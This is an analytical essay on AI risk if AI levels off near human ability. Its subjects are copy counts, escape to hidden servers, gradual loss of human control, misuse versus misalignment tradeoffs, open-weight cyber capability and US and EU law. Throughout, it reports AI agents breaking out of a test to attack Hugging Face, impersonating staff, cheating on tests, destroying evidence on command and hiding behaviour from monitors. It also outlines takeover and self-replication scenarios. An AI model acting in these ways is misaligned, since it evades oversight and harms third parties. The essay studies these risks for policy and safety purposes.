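Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so running one copy for a year takes about 3.15 × 10^21 operations. The computing power used for training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

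The calculation gives the number of copies that could run for a year, which can differ from the number that could run at once. If training took only three months, for example, the same hardware could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, but for three months.

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain, but his footnotes show that he didn't use its central figures. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training takes ten times the computing the report expected to be available in 2036. Using the central figure for each gives 3 million copies. Karnofsky says that central assumptions would give more copies than his. That is true if training also needs as much computing as the report's central estimate, but then human-level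 AI arrives later.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Later runs were probably larger, since the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 would have enough power for runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations.

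A developer also has more hardware than one training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about half of them to serve customers. A separate Epoch AI estimate implies that each H100 performs about 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second when running models.

| Hardware | Copies at 10^14 operations a second | Copies at 10^15 |
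|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run | 320 million for a year | 32 million |
| Largest run on a 2030 campus, high estimate | 95 million for a year | 9.5 million |
| Largest run on a 2030 campus, low estimate | 3.2 million for a year | 320,000 |
| Grok 4's training run | 160,000 for a year | 16,000 |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 4.2 million at once | 420,000 |

A developer with human-level AI and OpenAI's hardware of late 2025 could therefore have run a few million copies at most, and only by running nothing else on that hardware. But OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Three more years at that pace would raise the 4.2 million to about 270 million, close to Karnofsky's figure.

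All these estimates assume that 10^14 or 10^15 operations a second are enough to do the work of one person, and nobody knows whether they are. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* instead counts tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, each a little shorter than a word. In late 2025, GPT-5 was producing perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

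Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could do at all, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain comparison gives only about 100,000 for the same hardware, which is about 70 times smaller, although the article gives the ratio as 500. The number of copies is therefore uncertain by a factor of hundreds. It will also be lower if AI needs long reasoning to match a skilled person, since that takes more computing.

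The world's total supply is much larger than any one company's. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough copies of the best current models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, partly because the copies can run through nights and weekends. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures compare hours, not the quality of the work.

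Amodei expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as Karnofsky's 300 million at human speed, so the two estimates are closer than they look. But Amodei also expects the copies to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. If AI levels off near human ability, only his estimates of their number and speed apply.

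### What numbers add

Running more copies of an AI speeds up work that can be divided, while running each copy faster also speeds up work that must be done in order. If a plan takes 1,000 days of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, a copy working at 100 times human speed needs ten days, while 300 million copies at human speed still need 1,000. Many slow copies do just as well on work that splits up easily, such as trying stolen passwords at a million companies. Speed also makes it harder for people to respond. While a hospital's security staff sleep for eight hours, an attacker working at 100 times human speed gets through 100 working days.

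Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent to manage drug orders, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are affected each week, and the chance that 30 or more are is less than one in a million. If all the agents run the same model and always fail together, the average is still ten failures a week, but about one week in 100 every hospital is affected and none can send patients to a neighbour. Real systems would fall somewhere in between. Shared weaknesses also help attackers, because hidden text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others.

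Finally, copies may find it easy to work together, because they have had the same training and can read each other's notes. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in coordinated without permission, though they were all working on the same test. If a person commanded the copies, they wouldn't need to organise themselves, since he could give them orders.

The benefit of adding more AI copies is also limited. A manager suddenly given a million new staff would struggle to find useful work for them, and 300 million copies that think alike may produce far fewer ideas than 300 million people. Karnofsky's comparison with the world's workforce probably overstates what the copies could invent. It is a better guide to how much routine work they could do, including much hacking and fraud.

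### Could people stop them?

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop hostile AI systems by switching off their servers, because the systems could look for a "headquarters" where people couldn't reach them. They might use money, deception or blackmail to get people to rent servers for them, or use a company's servers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. He suggests that a huge number of copies could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

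The hardware requirements make this hard to believe at the scale his argument relies on. At 10^14 operations a second each, 300 million copies would need about 125 million H100 chips, nearly 180 times as many as in the largest data centre that Epoch AI lists. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could run about 24,000 copies and would use about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes. Better chips will improve these figures. Even 24,000 copies hacking without rest could do terrible damage, though they would be nothing like a rival civilisation.

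Karnofsky doesn't think running only a few copies of an AI would keep people safe, because it would leave a lot of spare hardware, which he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could break into some servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. Of these steps, OpenAI's models have so far demonstrated only the ability to break in.

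An off switch is less useful once people depend on the AI systems it controls. Hospitals that let an AI agent handle their drug orders might hesitate to shut it down on a suspicion, and Karnofsky expects AI to be running much of the economy before any conflict starts. He compares such a conflict to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance of winning together.

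Another objection is that AI has no body and the physical world is slow. Amodei answers that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This shows that AI could act in the physical world, but not that it could act quickly. Factories still take years to build, and drug trials take as long as patients take to recover. These delays protect people much better against an AI that has to build an army than against one that only has to crash the computers that run a power grid.

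Rival AIs might also keep each other in check. No company is close to a monopoly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that others hold much of the world's AI hardware. Karnofsky replies that a balance between companies doesn't help if the AIs all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other. The important comparison is then between the total strength of AI and that of humanity.

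It is far from certain that AIs would cooperate with one another. Two copies of the same model have the same training but may have opposite instructions, as when one guards a hospital and the other attacks it. Much also depends on their goals. Copies have little reason to help one another if each pursues a high score on its own task, but more reason if they all aim for the same change in the world. Karnofsky explains how AIs could communicate (they could open email accounts) better than he explains why they would agree. However, developers who train a model on answers from another company's model can pass on bad behavior, as Google DeepMind found with blackmail, so even models from rival companies may have traits in common.

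Karnofsky shows that human-level AI could be extremely powerful if it were numerous and united. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that the AIs would unite. That assumption matters much less in cases of misuse, because a government or company that controlled millions of obedient copies would give them a common purpose.

### Giving up control a little at a time

AI systems wouldn't have to fight for power that people had already given them. Paul Christiano described two ways that giving AI systems power could go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019).

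In the first, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. It is easier to measure whether the police record fewer crimes than whether people are safer, and easier to measure whether voters are satisfied than whether they understand what is going on. As AI gets better at improving the measured figures, those figures become a worse guide to what people care about, which is specification gaming on the scale of a society. The figures still look good, and by the time people realise that something is wrong, they rely on the same systems to find out what it is.

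Christiano's other story involves systems that have come to seek influence, perhaps because appearing helpful earned them a high score in training. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence. Then, under the strain of a war, natural disaster or major cyberattack, some automated systems fail, and others respond in ways that make things worse. People can't recover because they no longer know how to run things without AI. This could happen without any single system outwitting humanity and without the systems planning the collapse together.

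*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further and argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. Its co-authors include David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. The paper's argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need has given ordinary people some influence even where they had few formal rights. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions can neglect people without harming themselves.

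The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI would have the money to lobby for rules that favour it. A state that got most of its tax revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and AI-written media might persuade voters that this was normal. The same need for human helpers also restrains anyone who wants to seize power, but these losses could occur without anyone planning them.

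Even if AI is only as good as people and cheaper, companies can have a financial reason to leave its decisions unchecked at others' expense. Suppose that having a person check an AI's decisions adds 10% to a company's costs, while the errors that person catches would add 5%. The company will drop the checks even if those errors would cost everyone else an amount equal to 50% of the company's costs. A company that keeps the checks may lose business to a competitor that drops them.

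It is hard to say how far this loss of control would go. If AI never far exceeds human ability, people could still understand its work and relearn how to do it, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. They would also still own the companies and have the vote. Taking back control would be difficult but possible, though it would get harder every year as experienced staff retired. The argument is also harder to test than a forecast of an attack, because there is no obvious date by which it could be judged wrong.

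There are some early signs of dependence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The former officials' warning about the pace of the war on Iran is another sign. Neither case shows that people can no longer take decisions back.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that people can manage both dangers. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which is roughly what Karnofsky does when he compares it to a huge population of skilled people on another planet.

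Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how slowly new technology is adopted. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new power source, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill. They give the example of a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

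They also distinguish intelligence from power. However clever a system is, people decide what it can access, and they can limit it with ordinary measures such as audits, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. A system would have to do well on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. A system that followed its instructions without common sense would fail early, while the damage was still small.

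They doubt that developers can prevent much misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. The company that delivers the email can see whether the sender has contacted a million strangers, so it is in a better position to stop the fraud.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to adopt their view merely because GPT-5 had been a disappointment. Their argument is about what happens after a new ability exists, so a run of impressive models doesn't refute it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as recursive self-improvement. If AI levels off near human ability, no such discontinuity occurs, so this is the case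 in which their reassurance should be most likely to hold.

### The Brookings case

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is sceptical for a different reason. It mainly argues that general intelligence is a long way off. In July 2025, it argued that returns from larger training runs were diminishing and that newer models showed no sign of the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 still made up answers about 37% of the time. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The paper therefore recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

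The Brookings article accepts that AI systems already find unwanted ways to complete their tasks, and it supports research on misalignment. It argues that the consequences are limited because today's systems are narrow, and it calls the situation "vastly different" for general intelligence. Its reassurance therefore lasts only while AI remains narrow. Someone who accepted the whole article and then learned that AI had reached human level would have good reason to be alarmed, even if AI got no better after that.

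Evidence since then has weakened the case for the Brookings article's timetable. The article said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal technician. The agents that fell short as independent researchers in 2026 could do all the engineering for a project, so they had passed that standard. The article's claim that progress had stalled looks even weaker given METR's figures for task length.

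Its priorities have held up better. Most of the known harm from AI so far has come from misuse and mistakes with ordinary systems, and none of it from a machine trying to take over.

### Is adoption slow, and do ordinary safeguards work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption lags behind ability has good support. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the kinds of work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65% on average. In November, after newer models had come out, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models it tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. After returning from a few weeks' holiday in September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026).

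Some uses of AI are spreading faster. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Armed forces haven't waited for decades of testing either, as the use of Maven in Iran shows. This military use doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because they left military AI out of their analysis, but their analysis therefore omits one of the areas where AI can do the most damage.

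They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Since then, AI has easily beaten professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still hold on a strict reading, but the result goes against its spirit.

The record of ordinary safeguards is mixed. OpenAI's barriers failed to keep its models inside their test, but Hugging Face's security detected and stopped them. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's test of AI behaviour probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach any private data. Epoch AI's surveys of American adults found no detectable rise in cyber incidents between June and September, though that is only three months, and people may not know that someone has stolen their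 data. Still, these cases look more like the manageable problems that Narayanan and Kapoor expect than the start of a collapse.

The argument that slow adoption limits harm from AI is weaker against misuse than against misalignment. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. Slow adoption makes it less likely that a misaligned AI will be running a hospital, but it also leaves the hospital with older defences against attackers who use AI.

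### What the two sides disagree about

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people like Karnofsky and Christiano, but both sides accept that AI can do harm without being superintelligent, and neither side's argument depends on an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and forecasts of runaway progress. It is useful to compare the two sides on the assumption that AI plateaus near human ability, because this rules out runaway progress but leaves most of their disagreement.

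One dispute is whether good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on systems earning trust step by step. That works well against incompetence, since a careless agent will usually be careless with minor tasks too, but less well against a system that behaves because someone is checking, such as Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which would pass every early test. The tests on o3 suggest that a clean record under one grader may be weak evidence of what a system would do under another.

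They also disagree about whether people will stay cautious under pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and regulators that hold back a tool until it works, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this caution. Both can point to real cases, and the answer probably differs between fields, since a hospital can expect lawsuits if it harms patients, but an army may expect to lose a war if it holds back.

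The third question is whether people get another chance after a failure. If failures are scattered, people can learn from each one and repair the damage while everything else keeps working. Safety engineers have long dealt with failures like that. They have much less experience with thousands of copies of an AI system going wrong in the same week, or with a dependence on AI that nobody notices until they try to end it.

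Human-level AI might be enough help for someone who wanted to cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. A lasting loss of human control would take much more. Either huge numbers of AI copies would have to act together, and there is little evidence so far that they would, or people would have to keep handing decisions to AI for years without taking them back.

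## Do the remedies for one danger help against the other?

An AI agent that reliably follows instructions is less likely to crash a hospital's live servers to get a higher score. It is also more useful to a thief who tells it to lock the hospital's records. Developers who make AI more obedient may therefore reduce the danger of unintended consequences but increase the danger of misuse.

### The cost of obedience

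Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about AGI. A system with goals its developers didn't intend might take control away from people, but one that shared its operators' goals could let them dominate everyone else. A misaligned system would be much less useful to such operators, because a plan to seize power takes many steps and fails if the system keeps pursuing something else.

The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose goals the system serves. Everyone else is at risk if it serves only one company's directors, but nobody is left out if it serves every being whose interests count morally. So in principle, alignment doesn't have to increase the danger of misuse. But they accept that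 this offers little protection in practice, because anyone able to retrain the system can change whose goals it serves.

Whether an AI system keeps its original goals when its operators' goals change also matters. Suppose an army trains its drones to defend the constitution, and a new commander later decides to overthrow it. He can use the drones if they adopt whatever goals their commander has at the time, but not if they keep their original goals. But drones that keep their original goals are dangerous if the army made a mistake in training them, because it may be unable to correct the mistake. Safety researchers often want AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them, but people can also redirect such systems to a bad purpose.

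How much a method adds to misuse depends on how it works and who can apply it:

- Training on feedback, in which people or another AI rate a model's answers, usually aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to criminals, while harmlessness works against them. But a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness cheaply.
- Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering the patterns of activity inside its network. The same technique can make a model more honest or less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has.
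- Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for this to increase misuse, although it could preserve a bad goal as well as a good one.

They admit that the link from current methods to catastrophic misuse is speculative, and they have not measured the size of the effect. There is also some evidence that obedience and refusal can improve together. In Rivasseau's simulation, GPT-4.1 destroyed evidence whenever its user ordered it to, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the victim.

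Making AI systems more obedient may be worthwhile even where it increases misuse. Suppose that out of every 100 very capable systems, four would cause a disaster through unintended goals and one through misuse. A new training method makes the systems more obedient, so that one would cause a disaster through unintended goals and three through misuse. The total falls from five to four. If other measures then prevent half of the disasters from misuse, the total falls to 2.5.

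### Seven measures compared

Several measures avoid the tradeoff. The last column of the table shows how well each one works if anyone can download the model.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against unintended harm | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Helps | Helps or hurts | Easy to remove |
| Screening users | Helps | Does almost nothing | Impossible to enforce |
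| Limiting access to a model | Helps against outsiders, may hurt against insiders | Helps a little | Impossible to enforce |
| Testing before release | Helps | Helps | Helps only if it delays or stops the release |
| Monitoring agents | Helps | Helps | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Protecting model weights | Helps | Helps | Pointless |
| Hardening society | Helps | Helps | Still works |

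Training a model to refuse harmful requests has mixed effects because it can affect the model's own choices as well as its answers to users. A model that won't help anyone crash a hospital's servers may also be less likely to crash them on its own initiative, but if it firmly resists bad instructions, it might also resist its developer's attempts to correct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a model's tendency to preserve its goals could make an AI takeover more likely and some forms of misuse harder.

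Screening means checking who a customer is and what they want the model for. The thief might fail such a check, but the honest security firm whose agent brought down the hospital would pass.

Limiting access keeps the strongest models away from most criminals. It also leaves those models in fewer hands, which makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Limiting access does little to prevent unintended harm from models that a company uses internally, since the models that broke into Hugging Face included a prototype that OpenAI had not released.

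Testing can reveal both dangers, unless the model detects the test and behaves well because of it. Testing can also cause harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test for misuse.

Protecting a model's weights helps against misuse because anyone who steals them gets the same control over the model as its designers, and can remove its refusals and train it to serve the thief. The same protection makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. It does not stop the company's own staff from misusing the model.

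Hardening society means making it better able to withstand attacks and accidents, for instance by fixing software faster, keeping backups and preparing to make vaccines quickly. A hospital with good backups can recover its records whether a thief or a runaway AI agent deleted them. Hardening helps less when people have given the AI system access themselves. If a hospital lets an agent change drug orders, keeping outsiders off the network won't stop that agent from entering a bad one.

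Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures usually reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm. One exception is government funding for alignment research, because the money might go to methods that increase the risk of misuse. Another is the release of open-weight models.

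### What a delay of a few months gives defenders

Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. According to Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The two best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

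In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This estimate is closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because AISI measured the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that matched it, while Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on Epoch AI's scores the gap at its release was only four or five months. The gap at release is more useful to defenders, because attackers could download the model as soon as it came out.

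The gap on general tests may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. But a few months can make a big difference when models are improving fast. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

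The delay helps defenders only if they can use the closed models in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone then has to fix those flaws and get the fixes to users before a similar model becomes public.

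Publishing a fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could develop an attack from a published fix for the Firefox browser before the fix reached users. The attack took less than two days to develop and worked on all six versions tested. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Both browsers now get weekly updates, which may still be too slow. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep a fix private until it is ready to install.

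Once a model's weights are public, its developer has little control over it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in how open ones compare, but other testers have found similar results with similar models. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

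Lambert (2026) is more sceptical in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Earlier in the autumn, he had written that there was little public sign that much had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities, he still largely held this view but said he was nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. His argument counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a few months is a short time to judge a model that nobody can withdraw.

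Open weights also affect unintended harm. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions. If researchers find dangerous behavior in a closed model, the developer can correct it for every user at once, whereas people may keep running the faulty version of an open-weight model. But open weights let outside researchers study the model's internals and perhaps find the behavior sooner. They also let a hospital run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone.

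### How the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act covers both dangers together. Recital 110, in the law's explanatory preamble, mentions risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the Act's duties for the most advanced models depend on the models' capabilities and the computing power used to train them, not only on how people use them. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them.

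The Act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks they must always assess. Three are mainly about misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the code describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

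- giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Helping with a weapon is usually misuse, and evading control is usually misalignment. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, because a thief may have started the agent or it may have acted on its own. The law sensibly covers both cases, since a victim may not know which happened.

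SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't count as a loss of control under SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would cover incidents that harmed nobody but leave out the clause about deception. Without that clause, developers might not have to report a model that hid its behaviour but hadn't yet done any damage.

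Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, came out of the same effort as the Great American AI Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with two newer proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

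| Proposal | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

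The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before companies use them internally as well as before release. That would improve on testing only public products, since an unreleased model can also cause harm. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect. Testing rules also need enough skilled people to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that such a requirement would be only as strong as the government's capacity to keep up with new models.

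The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would clearly cover an agent that left its test environment and attacked another company. Its effect on misuse is less clear, because a user may intend an action that the developer did not. If only the developer's intention counts, a hospital could sue the developer whose model a thief had used against it. If the user's intention also counts, the hospital would need another legal claim, such as negligence.

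The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has drafted model legislation that imposes strict liability, so developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute argues that this would give developers a strong reason to make their AI models safe before release. It would partly answer Krueger's complaint about incentives, since developers would bear some of the cost of harm to outsiders.

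But a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the company responsible was worth $100 billion, the victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses from it. The threat of a lawsuit would also do little to deter a foreign developer with few assets in the country, or one that expected to win a race before any case reached court.

### Who decides what a government may do?

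Lawmakers who write laws against misuse usually assume that the government is trying to prevent it. In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security.

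On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

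The dispute resembles the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. A developer that can restrict its model can prevent a government from misusing it, but the same ability means that the developer might change or limit a system that an army depends on in wartime. The army could avoid this risk by using a model that nobody else controls, but then no outsider could stop the army from misusing it.

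Google DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on the developer's intent, so Anthropic, as the developer, would decide what counted as misuse. Using the intent of anyone in command wouldn't settle the question either, because armies intend to harm enemy soldiers and the laws of war often permit it. People have to agree on which harms are wrong before they can call a particular use misuse.

There is a good case against leaving this to a company, because voters can't remove its chief executive and a private veto over military decisions would also concentrate power. But a government is a poor judge of its own conduct, and existing law may permit surveillance that used to be impractical because it needed thousands of analysts. It would be better for a legislature to set limits and for independent courts to enforce them against both sides. The two rulings concern how the government treated a supplier,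 not which uses of AI are acceptable, so they don't set these limits. Nor does the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the government would license advanced models and also be an important customer for them. A regulator inside the government might catch a model that could help terrorists but approve one that could help officials spy on their opponents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests routinely cover misuse by a model's designers, and it would make sense for the tests to cover misuse by governments too.

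### Measures that don't depend on a singularity

Limiting access helps most when AI improves steadily. If closed models keep improving and open ones stay a few months behind, defenders get a new head start with each generation. If AI stops improving, open-weight models will probably catch up, and limits on access will then give no lasting protection. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, already think it is too late to keep powerful hacking AI from malicious users.

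Hardening society would still be useful if AI stopped advancing, because it doesn't depend on keeping a model secret or on knowing who or what is behind an attack. It also guards against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted even if AI proved less dangerous than expected. It would be least reliable in an intelligence explosion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society could do little to constrain a sufficiently powerful system that was already trying to take over. This objection is much weaker if AI never becomes that powerful.

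Monitoring AI agents and testing them before release are worthwhile at today's abilities, because models have already attacked real companies, both with and without a person's instructions. Protecting the weights of closed models is also worthwhile as long as those models are more capable than the ones anyone can download.

The case for limiting how fast capabilities grow depends more on how AI progresses from here. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require human oversight of AI research and, in effect, ban its full automation. That power would matter most if AI research began to accelerate itself. If progress continued steadily, the power could still give defenders and regulators more time, but it would also delay useful work. If progress stopped, there would be nothing to slow down.
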